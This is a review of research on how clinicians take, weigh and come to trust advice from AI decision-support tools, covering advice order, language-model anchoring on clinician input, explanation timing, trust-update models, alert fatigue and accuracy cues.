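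Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested the effect of showing AI advice before or after physicians made their own judgement. The trial involved 70 American physicians and a version of GPT-4 instructed to collaborate on diagnosis. The physicians had an hour to work on up to six written cases. Graders scored the physicians' possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

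In the AI-first group, 27 physicians could consult the AI from the beginning. In the AI-second group, 43 physicians answered using ordinary resources such as search engines and medical references, pasted their answers into the system, and then revised them. The system also produced a synthesis that listed where physician and AI agreed or disagreed and gave criticisms of each diagnosis. This synthesis appeared automatically in the AI-second group but was optional in the AI-first group, so the order of advice was not the only difference between them.

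| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians before seeing the AI | 75% |
| AI second | 82% |
| AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Both groups scored significantly higher than physicians without AI. The difference of 3.0 points between the two orders was not significant (95% interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was designed to detect a difference of 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would most affect a patient's care, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). After physicians in the AI-second group saw the AI's advice, their scores on these parts rose in 52 of 146 cases and fell in 12.

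The trial does not report how often physicians followed right and wrong advice, so it cannot show which order made them more selective. Its AI scored well above the unaided physicians, which favours any design that gives the advice more influence.

### How readily clinicians change a first answer

The veterinary radiologists who judged first revised only 70 of their 10,560 answers, about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI's flags. Other clinicians have revised far more often. In Huang, Ling and colleagues' *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), five junior endocrinology specialists diagnosed difficult cases and then saw the output of a language-model system that searches the medical literature. When the system disagreed with a wrong first diagnosis, individual specialists corrected it 35% to 47% of the time.

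Clinicians may find it easier to add something they missed than to withdraw something they chose. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), nine primary care physicians followed guidelines 50.5% of the time without help. When they didn't, it was mostly because they left out tests, treatments or safety checks. After reviewing AI recommendations, they followed guidelines 70.0% of the time, with very few harmful changes.

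The X-ray results follow the same pattern. The published percentages imply that radiologists added about 10% of the findings they had missed but the AI had flagged, and withdrew only about 2% of the findings they had reported but the AI had not flagged. However, every answer defaulted to "no", so some of the missed findings may not have been deliberate judgements.

*Assessing the impact of AI on physician decision-making for mental health treatment* (Ryan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar asymmetry among 420 primary care physicians. Each read about a patient with symptoms of depression or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and judged whether the patient was a good candidate for an antidepressant or a referral. They then read an AI recommendation and made a final decision. The table shows how many changed their decision.

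| First judgement | AI agreed | AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Do not treat or refer | 18.2% | 66.7% |
| Treat or refer | 4.6% | 21.6% |

Some physicians changed their decision even when the AI agreed with them, so the raw figures overstate its influence. Subtracting those changes leaves an effect of about 48 percentage points for advice to act and 17 for advice not to. Ryan and colleagues suggest that physicians may fear liability if they decline an action that a tool has explicitly recommended. Alternatively, those who first decided against treatment may have been less sure of themselves, which would also explain why more of them changed when the AI agreed.

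Physicians also seemed either to underestimate the AI's influence or to be reluctant to admit it. Of those the AI advised to treat, contrary to their first judgement, 66.7% switched, but only 26.7% said they would have decided differently without the AI. A longer description of the tool made no difference to their decisions.

The study shows that recording a judgement does not stop clinicians from abandoning it, especially when the advice is to do something. All 420 physicians recorded their judgement before seeing the advice, so the study cannot show whether this order reduced the advice's influence. It also had no correct answer, so a switch could have been an improvement or a mistake.

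### When the AI anchors on the clinician

A language model's second opinion may not be independent if its input includes the clinician's answer. Everett and colleagues instructed their system to analyse each case before considering the physician's view. In a sample of 58 cases, this analysis included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the AI had received them, compared with 3% when it had not. A physician who saw this agreement in the synthesis could have mistaken it for independent confirmation.

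In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) ran simulations with 61 published cases and 21 configurations of eight models. When the prompt included a clinician's list of diagnoses that left out the correct one, the models were on average 5.4 percentage points less likely to include the correct diagnosis themselves. The drop was significant for 14 of the 21 configurations. It was almost 30 points for GPT-4o but not measurable for Gemini 3 Pro. An expert's list made the models 20.4 points more likely to include the correct diagnosis, partly because they could copy it from the list.

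Developers can avoid much of this by having the model answer before it receives the clinician's view, then comparing the two. Lopez and colleagues also found that telling the model the clinician was unsure recovered the lost accuracy in the three models they tested this on. With either approach, the physician can still judge the case before seeing the model's advice.

### Order and trust

The veterinary radiologists who judged first found the AI useful for 17% of images, compared with 36% for those who saw its advice immediately (p = 0.11). Those who judged first had already finished their work when they saw the advice, and few wanted to reopen it. In the diagnosis trial, 96% of physicians in the AI-first group and 95% in the AI-second group said they would use the tool in their daily work. They may have found a written critique of their reasoning more worth the interruption than the radiologists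 found a set of flags. The physicians had also volunteered for a study of AI, so they may have been unusually favourable towards it.

*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) tested a risk-prediction tool with 16 participants who worked in nephrology (kidney medicine) or obstetrics. One group assessed five patients with the tool and then five others without it, and the other group did the reverse. Trust was almost identical in the two groups, at 5.19 and 5.18 out of 7 (p = 0.987). Nobody gave a judgement and then saw advice about the same patient, so the result provides little evidence about anchoring. With so few participants, the study could also have missed a difference in trust of almost a full point.

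Patients may prefer physicians to form a view before consulting AI. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (2026), people who read about medical consultations volunteered this preference.

### Explanations always, on request or on disagreement

Designers also have to decide when to show an explanation. They can show it with every piece of advice, on request, or only when the clinician and the tool disagree. The last option usually requires the clinician to enter a judgement first, so that the tool can compare it with its own advice.

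Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, interviewed 16 HIV-care staff, including four physicians, about a prototype that showed a patient's risk of viral failure (when treatment no longer controls the virus). They report that participants wanted more explanation when the prediction differed from their own view. The one participant quoted on this would click to find out why the AI called a patient high-risk if their own estimate was moderate or low, but probably would not if the two matched. This is one person's account of what they would do with a static mock-up and hypothetical patients, so it is weak evidence of how clinicians behave.

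The argument for explaining disagreements is still reasonable. When the clinician and the AI disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so these cases deserve the clinician's limited attention. Explaining every prediction would also add text to many cases where the decision was never in doubt.

Other participants in the HIV study wanted the reasons so that they could choose what to do. One said that if half of a patient's risk came from a lack of transport, they would deal with that first. Such a clinician needs the explanation even when they agree that the risk is high, and would not get it if the system showed it only when they disagreed.

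A more serious weakness is that no one examines the errors that the clinician and the tool share. Suppose a decision has two possible answers, and the clinician is wrong for 20 of 100 patients and the tool for 15. The table compares what happens when their errors are independent with what happens when they tend to be wrong about the same patients.

| Per 100 patients | Independent errors | Overlapping errors |
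|---|---|---|
| Both right | 68 | 75 |
| Disagree, so the explanation appears | 29 | 15 |
| Both wrong, so no explanation appears | 3 | 10 |
| Share of agreements that are wrong | 4% | 12% |

The explanation appears for 12 of the tool's 15 mistakes if its errors are independent of the clinician's, but for only 5 if they overlap. Overlap also makes the tool look more dependable, because there are fewer disagreements. Errors can overlap because a case is misleading, because the tool was trained on records in which clinicians made the same mistake, or because a language model has copied the clinician's answer.

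Always showing explanations might not expose these errors. Clinicians in earlier experiments seldom used explanations to detect wrong advice, and a clinician who already agrees with the advice has little reason to read critically. In *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI* (Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026), 12 clinicians working on complex written cases tended to scan a language model's output for a single detail that confirmed their view, then move on.

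Showing explanations only on request keeps the screen short, but clinicians see them only if they ask. In the nephrology and obstetrics study, senior clinicians inspected points on the patient's risk curve more than three times as often as junior ones, who may have needed the check more. Only three junior clinicians had usable recordings, so this difference needs confirmation. Zhu and colleagues recommend showing the overall risk trend and the three main factors first, and further detail on request, but Rahdari and colleagues found that clinicians disliked layered interfaces.

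A compromise is to keep one or two main reasons visible, show the conflicting evidence automatically when the clinician's judgement and the tool's advice differ, and ask for a closer look at a random sample of cases where they match. The random checks would take little effort and could show how often both are wrong. None of these studies tested that combination.

### Time pressure and the cost of each step

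Each added step takes time and gives clinicians a reason to work around the tool. In the diagnosis trial, physicians took 631 seconds per case with AI first and 688 with AI second. The 57-second difference was not significant, but it would add up to 19 minutes over 20 patients. It grew to 92 seconds when the researchers excluded six physicians in the AI-second group who had not always followed the procedure. Some had pasted in only the case, without their own answers. If 6 of 43 volunteers did not always follow the procedure with a facilitator present, clinicians on a busy ward would probably depart from it more often.

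The veterinary radiologists spent about 190 seconds per image whether they saw the AI's advice before or after making their own judgement. Yet those who judged first were less likely to say that the AI had made them faster, with an average rating of 2.5 out of 7 compared with 4.2. A step can therefore seem to slow clinicians down even when it adds no measurable time, and they may decide whether to use a tool based on that impression.

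Designers can reduce the extra effort by building the first judgement into work clinicians already do. In the second phase of Rahdari and colleagues' study, five clinicians wrote a note to a specialist and then used it as their prompt. They engaged more deeply with the answer than the seven clinicians in the first phase, who had used the AI as they liked. However, different people took part in each phase. Such a note also includes what the clinician suspects, which could make the model more likely to repeat any mistake the clinician has made.

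Another option is to show advice immediately but require extra thought in a few cases. Fogliato and colleagues suggest asking radiologists to write down their reasons when they disagree with high-confidence AI advice about a critical finding. This would save time on routine cases, but it makes agreeing easier than disagreeing. Hurried clinicians might accept more of the AI's high-confidence errors to avoid the extra work.

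In an emergency, withholding advice until the clinician has recorded a judgement can defeat the purpose of the advice. A sepsis alarm is useful because it may alert a doctor who has not yet thought of sepsis and so has no judgement to record. Trauma teams had often decided before the recommendation appeared, even though no one had asked them to judge first. Requiring clinicians to answer first makes more sense for a scan or a diagnosis that can wait a few minutes, particularly when the tool is known to make errors that they could catch.

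## How trust changes as clinicians accept and reject advice

Most of the experiments described so far tested clinicians on a few cases in a single session. A doctor on a ward may see advice from the same tool hundreds of times, and the outcome each time can change how they treat the tool's later advice. This experience could calibrate their trust without any change to how the advice is worded or explained, but they would have to find out how often the tool is right and give suitable weight to its successes and failures.

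### A model of learning from successes and failures

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, represent trust as a number between 0 and 1 that changes after every case. They use a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each value between 0 and 1 is. Two positive numbers, α and β, set its shape, and its mean is the person's predicted trust:

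trust = α / (α + β).

Each success adds a fixed weight to α, and each failure adds a fixed weight to β. The starting values of α and β represent the person's opinion before the first case. The larger their sum, the more evidence it takes to change that opinion.

Suppose a success is worth 1, a failure is worth 3, and a doctor starts with α = 6 and β = 4.

| Event | α | β | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
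| Start | 6 | 4 | 0.60 |
| Five successes | 11 | 4 | 0.73 |
| One failure | 11 | 7 | 0.61 |
| Nine more successes | 20 | 7 | 0.74 |

One failure cancels almost all the trust that five successes had built, and it takes nine more to restore it.

A failure can lower trust more than a success raises it, even when both have the same weight. If a failure were also worth 1, the doctor's first success would raise trust from 0.60 to 0.64, while a first failure would lower it to 0.55. This happens whenever trust is above one half, because a failure is then more surprising than a success. A sharp drop after an error therefore does not by itself show that people give errors too much weight.

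The weights matter most in the long run. If a tool is right a share q of the time, a success is worth w₁ and a failure is worth w₂, trust settles at

qw₁ / (qw₁ + (1 − q)w₂).

With equal weights this equals q, so trust settles at the tool's reliability. If failures count three times as much, trust settles at 0.75 for a tool that is right 90% of the time and at 0.57 for one that is right 80% of the time. Clinicians would then remain too suspicious however much experience they had with the tool. This assumes that a trust of 0.75 means expecting the tool to be right 75% of the time, but an answer on a questionnaire may not mean that.

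The model also implies that experienced users' trust changes slowly. After 100 cases with 90 successes, the doctor's trust is 0.74, and another failure lowers it only to 0.72. That stability is useful while the tool stays the same. But if a software update then left the tool right only half the time, trust would still be 0.62 after 20 more cases, although it would eventually fall to 0.25. Guo and Yang assume that reliability is constant, which is risky for a hospital that updates its software or starts treating different patients.

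### Evidence that errors count for more

Guo and Yang fitted the model to data from 39 people, who each completed 100 rounds of a simulated surveillance task. Participants steered four drones while checking images for threats, helped by automatic warnings that were 70%, 80% or 90% reliable. They rated their trust after every round. For most of them, the fitted weight for a failure was larger than the weight for a success. The equations don't force this result, so it is evidence that failures affect trust more than successes do, though the participants were young adults who saw each outcome immediately.

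The model's predictions typically missed people's ratings by about 0.07 on the scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.10 and 0.14 for two older models. These predictions required each person's ratings from the first ten rounds and every tenth round after that. The model did not fit people whose trust swung up and down throughout, or the four who reported almost no trust from start to finish. A hospital that tracked only its staff's average trust could miss a clinician who had never trusted the tool.

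A different kind of asymmetry appears when AI corrects a human expert. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people played students planning their courses with a human adviser. In some versions the adviser missed an invalid choice. The adviser either worked alone, asked an AI assistant to check the plan, or had an assistant that monitored the conversation and flagged errors automatically. All participants ended up with a valid plan.

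People who saw an error trusted the adviser less and were less willing to use the adviser again, even though the error was harmless. The AI assistant gained no corresponding trust for catching the error. The loss of trust in the adviser looked smallest when the AI monitored automatically, but the differences between the versions were not significant.

The participants were in the position of a patient watching a doctor use AI, so the result is weak evidence of how doctors judge their own tools. It suggests that a visible safety check may protect the plan without protecting the doctor's reputation. Each participant had only one interaction, so the experiment compares people who saw an error with people who did not, but cannot show how anyone's trust changed over time.

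### Repairing trust after an error

In the Beta model, only further successes can restore trust. The doctor in the example needed nine. A tool that is right 90% of the time averages nine successes for every failure, so trust would only just recover before the next error.

Researchers have also tried to repair trust through what a system communicates. *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (Henrique and Santos, 2025) describes a theoretical model by de Visser and colleagues in which a machine responds to lost trust with an apology, a denial or a promise, and to excessive trust with a warning. It also cites experiments by Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves in which similar actions influenced trust. Kim and colleagues cite work by Han and Ko in which corrective exchanges partly restored trust after a conspicuous error had destroyed it.

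The Beta model can represent an apology as a reduction in the weight of the failure. If the apology cut the weight from 3 to 1, the doctor's trust after the error would be 0.69 instead of 0.61. The apology would not make the tool more reliable, so the higher trust would be an improvement only if trust would otherwise have fallen too far. A persuasive apology would do harm if the tool warranted less trust.

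If an AI tool has misread a laboratory unit, for example, the hospital can tell clinicians what went wrong, which patients it affected, and when the developers corrected it. This is more useful than an apology because it gives clinicians a reason to discount the old error, now that its cause has been fixed. They also learn which earlier advice to look at again.

### When the outcome is late or never seen

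Guo and Yang acknowledge that their model needs the result of each task immediately. Clinical results are often not available that quickly. A radiologist may never hear what a biopsy found. If a doctor gives antibiotics after a sepsis alert and the patient recovers, the doctor cannot easily tell whether the treatment worked or the patient never had sepsis.

Clinicians' decisions also affect what they can learn about a tool. A doctor who rejects advice to order a scan does not see what the scan would have shown. Clinicians who stop following a tool's advice may therefore stop collecting the evidence that could restore their trust, so a few early errors could lead to lasting under-reliance on a good tool.

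Without outcomes, clinicians still know whether the tool agreed with them. Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, give the formula for how often two independent judges agree on a decision with two possible answers. If c is the probability that the clinician is right and q the probability that the tool is right, then

agreement = cq + (1 − c)(1 − q).

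The first term covers cases where both are right, and the second covers cases where both are wrong. The table applies the formula to a good tool and a mediocre one.

| Clinician's own accuracy | Agreement with a tool that is right 90% of the time | Agreement with a tool that is right 70% of the time | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 70% | 20 |
| 80% | 74% | 62% | 12 |
| 60% | 58% | 54% | 4 |
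| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |

A clinician who takes a tool's agreement rate as its accuracy will underrate the good tool, and weaker clinicians will underrate it most. The clinician who is right 60% of the time has the most to gain from the good tool but sees it disagree in 42% of cases. That clinician can also hardly tell the two tools apart, because over 100 cases chance typically shifts an agreement rate by about five points, which is more than the difference between the two tools' rates.

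Clinicians who knew their own accuracy could correct for this by solving the formula for q. But without seeing outcomes, they have no more evidence about their own accuracy than about the tool's.

### How people learn from agreement

Pescetelli and Yeung tested whether people use agreement in this way. Participants judged which of two briefly shown boxes contained more dots, heard the opinion of one of four virtual advisers, and could then revise their answer. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that everyone's first answers were right about 71% of the time. Half of the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the other half received no feedback.

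In the first experiment, with 46 volunteers, the advisers' errors were independent of the participants'. Accurate advisers influenced participants more than inaccurate ones did, even without feedback. Agreement was a reasonable guide to accuracy here because, when people are usually right, an accurate adviser agrees with them more often.

The second experiment, with another 46 people, broke the link between agreement and accuracy. Two of the four advisers show what this involved:

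| Adviser | Agreed when the participant was right | Agreed when the participant was wrong | Adviser's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, often disagreed | 79% | 17% | 80% |
| Inaccurate, often agreed | 79% | 83% | 60% |

One adviser was valuable because it usually disagreed when the participant had made a mistake. Another shared the participant's mistakes, so its agreement was a slight sign that the participant was wrong. When participants received feedback, they trusted accurate advisers more, though agreement still had a smaller effect. Without feedback, their trust ratings depended on agreement, and accuracy made no detectable difference. Similarly, clinicians could come to trust a model trained on their past decisions because it repeats their mistakes.

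People make the same inference about AI. In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) asked 301 online workers to predict whether a speed-dater would want to see their partner again. For the first 20 predictions, the researchers chose cases on which most people felt confident. They created three simulated models that were each right 70% of the time but agreed with participants' first answers in about 45%, 67% or 90% of cases, and they didn't tell participants which answers were right.

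All three models then gave identical advice on ten harder cases. Seeing more agreement earlier led people to follow this advice more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong, and to believe that the model was more accurate, competent and reliable. There was no sign that it made them better at choosing which advice to follow.

In a second experiment, Lu and Yin told 466 people that their model had been either 50% or 80% accurate on the first 20 cases. Participants' reliance then depended on the stated accuracy, and their past agreement with the model no longer had a significant effect. A hospital could similarly tell clinicians how often a tool has been right for the hospital's own patients, although doctors with years of training may respond differently from online workers predicting the outcomes of dates.

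Lu and Yin point out that someone who relies entirely on a model's stated average accuracy may ignore what they could learn about the model from agreeing or disagreeing with it. Clinicians also can't tell from an overall accuracy of 80% which fifth of the advice is wrong.

### Assistants that are consistently wrong

A conversational assistant can argue for its answer, which might make it harder to notice that it is often wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this with psychology undergraduates. Each student answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and facts, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI language model. The researchers instructed the model to argue for an assigned answer, whether right or wrong. The students knew only that the model might sometimes be wrong.

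In the third experiment, with 420 students, the assistant was either right in all of the first four discussions or wrong in all of them. On the fifth question, which the student had answered correctly with about 95% confidence, the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. Some students saw only a one-line message naming that answer instead of having a conversation. The table shows how many students gave up their right answer.

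| Form of advice | Assistant previously right | Assistant previously wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| One-line message, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| One-line message, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

When students learned the correct answer after each discussion, they became much less willing to follow an assistant that had been wrong. Without this feedback, the assistant's record made no significant difference. These results fit the Beta model's assumption that people need to see outcomes.

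Feedback also made students more vulnerable to an assistant's one error. Two thirds of those who had seen a conversational assistant succeed four times then followed its wrong advice over an answer they were almost sure of. They had learned correctly that the assistant was usually right, but trust that matches a tool's overall reliability can still be badly wrong for a particular case. This matters more for better clinical tools, because clinicians will have a long record of successes in mind when they meet a rare mistake.

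Conversations persuaded 42% of students overall, compared with 17% for one-line messages that advised the same answer. Both forms were more persuasive when the assistant had a good record, and Jones and colleagues found no significant difference between the two increases on their main measure. Students may have learned how well the assistant's answer predicted the correct one without developing anything like personal trust in it.

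In an earlier experiment in the same paper, with 128 students and no feedback, the students noticed a difference in the assistants' quality but did not act on it. They rated the consistently right assistant as less often mistaken than the consistently wrong one (3.0 compared with 4.0 on a seven-point scale), but the two were about equally persuasive (90% and 89%) on the final question, which the students had been unsure about.

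Jones and colleagues also report that students' reliance tended to start high and fall only when they saw evidence of errors. In the Beta model, this corresponds to a large starting α. This differs from the common view that a new tool has to earn sceptical users' trust, though clinicians may well start with less trust than undergraduates.

These findings seem to contradict Pescetelli and Yeung, whose participants could identify accurate advisers without feedback when errors were independent. The study design probably explains much of the difference. Jones and colleagues made the assistant agree with every student on exactly two of the first four questions, so students could not use agreement to judge the assistant's accuracy.

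The students also knew little about the subject, and their unaided answers were right only about half the time. A specialist has more knowledge to check an argument against, so the effects may differ in size among clinicians.

### Alert records from deployed systems

Hospitals and clinics have years of records of how clinicians respond to automatic alerts, which are one kind of advice. These records usually show that clinicians override alerts, meaning they dismiss them and continue, at very high rates. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) cite override rates between 49% and 96% in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*.

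Their own study followed 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City for three and a half years. The clinicians received almost 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and about 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings. Nurse practitioners were about four times as likely as physicians to accept a drug warning, but both groups rarely did (0.9% versus 0.2%).

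People often blame such figures on alert fatigue, a term that covers at least two ideas. One is overload, in which clinicians receive more alerts than they can sort through, many of them uninformative. The other is desensitisation, in which an alert loses its effect as clinicians get used to it. Removing uninformative alerts should reduce overload, while changing an alert's appearance might counter desensitisation.

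Ancker and colleagues found more support for overload. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit. They were also 10% less likely to accept one for each increase of five percentage points in the share of repeats, which were reminders they had already received for the same patient that year. More than a quarter of the typical clinician's reminders were repeats. The number of patients or visits made no significant difference, so acceptance seemed to depend on the alerts and the complexity of the work rather than on how busy a clinician was.

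If the first association is causal, adding reminders can reduce the total number that clinicians act on. Suppose a clinician sees three reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them, or 0.6 per visit. With two more reminders, the acceptance rate would fall to 20% × 0.7 × 0.7, or 9.8%, and the clinician would accept only 0.49 of the five per visit. However, the study did not randomly assign how many reminders clinicians received, so other differences between those who received more and those who received fewer could explain part of the association.

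The evidence on desensitisation is mixed. Ancker and colleagues tracked 46 clinicians' responses to six newly introduced reminders and found no steady decline, but six reminders are too few to show that desensitisation is rare. The researchers also cite another study in which responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

Falling acceptance does not necessarily mean falling trust either. A doctor who has already decided that a drug's benefit outweighs the risk of an interaction will dismiss the same warning at the next visit because it adds nothing new. The doctor's opinion of the system may not have changed.

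### What an override rate leaves out

An override rate combines justified rejections of wrong alerts with unjustified rejections of right ones. Suppose two wards each receive 100 alerts, of which 10 are right, and both override 90. One ward could have rejected only the 90 wrong alerts, while the other rejected all 10 right alerts and 80 wrong ones.

| | Right alerts accepted | Wrong alerts overridden | Override rate | Discrimination |
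|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ward A | 10 of 10 | 90 of 90 | 90% | 100 points |
| Ward B | 1 of 10 | 81 of 90 | 90% | 0 points |

Ward A accepts every correct alert and rejects every wrong one, while ward B accepts one alert in ten whether it is right or wrong. An administrator who saw only their identical override rates might try to correct a problem that ward A does not have.

High override rates can be appropriate. A clinician who correctly judged every sepsis alert that Wong and colleagues studied would reject the alert in 74% to 87% of the hospital encounters that had one. Low trust in such an alert is also accurate. If an alert is right 20% of the time, the Beta model with equal weights gives a trust of 0.20. If false alarms count three times as much as correct alerts, trust falls to about 0.08, which is too low. The override rate alone doesn't show whether a clinician's trust is accurate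 or too low.

Researchers rarely record whether clinicians were right to override an alert. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews of alerts aimed at physicians. Ten reported override rates, but only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate. Only one review defined a measure of alert fatigue, and it used the number of alerts.

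Ray and colleagues describe a study in which drug-interaction warnings had the highest rate of inappropriate overrides but not the highest override rate. Ranking alerts by how often clinicians override them would therefore have identified the wrong type of alert as the main problem. They propose measuring alert fatigue as a lasting fall in appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, after accounting for other causes. Nobody has validated this measure yet, and it requires someone to judge which responses were appropriate.

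The records also simplify what clinicians do. A doctor who dismisses an interaction warning but lowers the dose has adapted the advice rather than accepted or rejected it, yet the system may record only an override. Records can also overstate acceptance. Ancker and colleagues counted a reminder as accepted if the clinician clicked "accept" or opened the suggested set of orders, which does not guarantee that the patient received the care.

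Some systems ask clinicians to give a reason for each override. A reviewer can check a reason such as "patient has taken both drugs for years" against the patient's record, and developers could use repeated reasons to decide which alerts to remove. But a clinician in a hurry may type anything that closes the window. Having to explain disagreement also makes accepting advice the easier option, so a lower override rate after a system starts asking for reasons would not show that decisions had improved.

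Asking people to report a system's faults may also lower their opinion of it. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020), people who gave a system corrective feedback believed it was less accurate than people who gave none did, whether or not its accuracy changed over time. They also seemed to trust it less. The experiment did not involve clinical alerts, but it is a reason for hospitals to measure trust as well as overrides when they start asking clinicians why they override alerts. Clinicians might respond better if they could see that their reasons had led to changes, but in the experiment even real improvements did not remove the effect.

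### Telling physicians how accurate the advice is

When clinicians cannot learn a tool's accuracy from outcomes, designers can tell them how accurate it is. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), a randomised trial published in June, tested this with 72 physicians who had received training in AI. The physicians worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, an OpenAI language model. The researchers had planted clinically significant errors in three of the six recommendations.

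The control group saw the recommendations alone. The other group also saw two cues:

- **A benchmark accuracy** told physicians how well ChatGPT had performed on a standard test, to set their general expectations.
- **A case-specific rating** gave a numerical accuracy score and a coloured traffic light for the recommendation in front of them. The score was the average of ratings by three language models from different families.

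Reviewers graded each physician's diagnostic reasoning without knowing the physician's group. The group with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The benefit is statistically clear, but its size is uncertain.

The cues probably made physicians more selective, since general scepticism does not improve accuracy when half the advice is right. This reasoning is weaker for open-ended cases. A difference in overall scores also cannot show whether physicians rejected more of the planted errors, made better use of the correct recommendations, or both.

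Because every physician in the second group saw both cues, the trial cannot show which one helped. The traffic light seems the more likely cause, since the benchmark figure was the same for right and wrong advice. The figure also described ChatGPT's performance on other cases, and a good score could have encouraged trust in the trial's recommendations, half of which the researchers had made wrong. But Lu and Yin found that a stated accuracy figure can by itself change reliance, so the benchmark may have contributed.

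The traffic light's value depends on whether the rating models make the same errors as the tool. In an invented example, a tool that chooses between two possible answers is right for 80 of 100 patients, and the light turns red for 8 of its 80 right answers and 14 of its 20 errors. A doctor who follows green advice and rejects red advice is right for 86 patients. If the rating models make most of the same errors as the tool and the light turns red for only 6 of them, the same doctor is right for 78 patients, fewer than the 80 from following the tool every time. The other 14 errors get a green light.

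The trial may have been a favourable test of the ratings. Researchers inserted the errors deliberately, so the rating models had no reason to make the same ones. The models might be less able to spot mistakes that ChatGPT makes by itself, particularly if they and ChatGPT learned from similar text. Errors were also far more common than most hospitals would accept in a tool. When errors are rare, most red lights could mark correct advice, and clinicians might learn to ignore them as they do other alerts.

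### Framing effects over months of use

It is unclear how any of this depends on framing. The main framing experiments with clinicians lasted one session each. Ancker and colleagues followed clinicians for years but did not compare different wordings of the same alert.

Research on trust has also relied heavily on single measurements. *Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Clinical Decision Support Systems Among Health Care Workers* (Tun, Abdul Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 27 studies published between 2020 and November 2024. Sixteen were qualitative, six used mixed methods, four were surveys at one point in time, and one compared suggestions written by AI with suggestions written by people. The review lists none as longitudinal, meaning that it followed the same people over time. The review did not look specifically for framing effects, and its search ended two years ago, so other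 researchers may have tracked those effects over months.

Framing probably affects how trust develops, because it can change what clinicians count as a failure. A single wrong recommendation is an obvious error, whereas a list may seem successful if it contains the right treatment. Suppose a model's first choice is right for 70% of patients and its top three choices include the right one for 90%. If a failure counts three times as much as a success, trust in the single recommendation would settle at 0.44 and trust in the list at 0.75, although the same model produced both.

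The higher trust would be reasonable if clinicians used the list only as a set of possibilities, but excessive if they habitually chose the first item. Errors could be even harder to notice with a descriptive flag, because "high risk" is not clearly wrong when the patient recovers.

Softer wording could also reduce how much clinicians learn about a tool. If they follow suggestions less often than recommendations, they will see fewer results of the tool's advice, and their first impression will last longer. They would then be slower to lose trust in a poor tool or gain trust in a good one.

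A hospital could test these predictions by randomly assigning clinicians to different framings of the same model's output and following them for several months. It would need to record their responses to right and wrong advice separately, measure their trust at intervals, and note which outcomes each clinician saw. Without a record of the outcomes seen, researchers could not tell whether the framing had changed how clinicians learned from errors or only how many errors they noticed.
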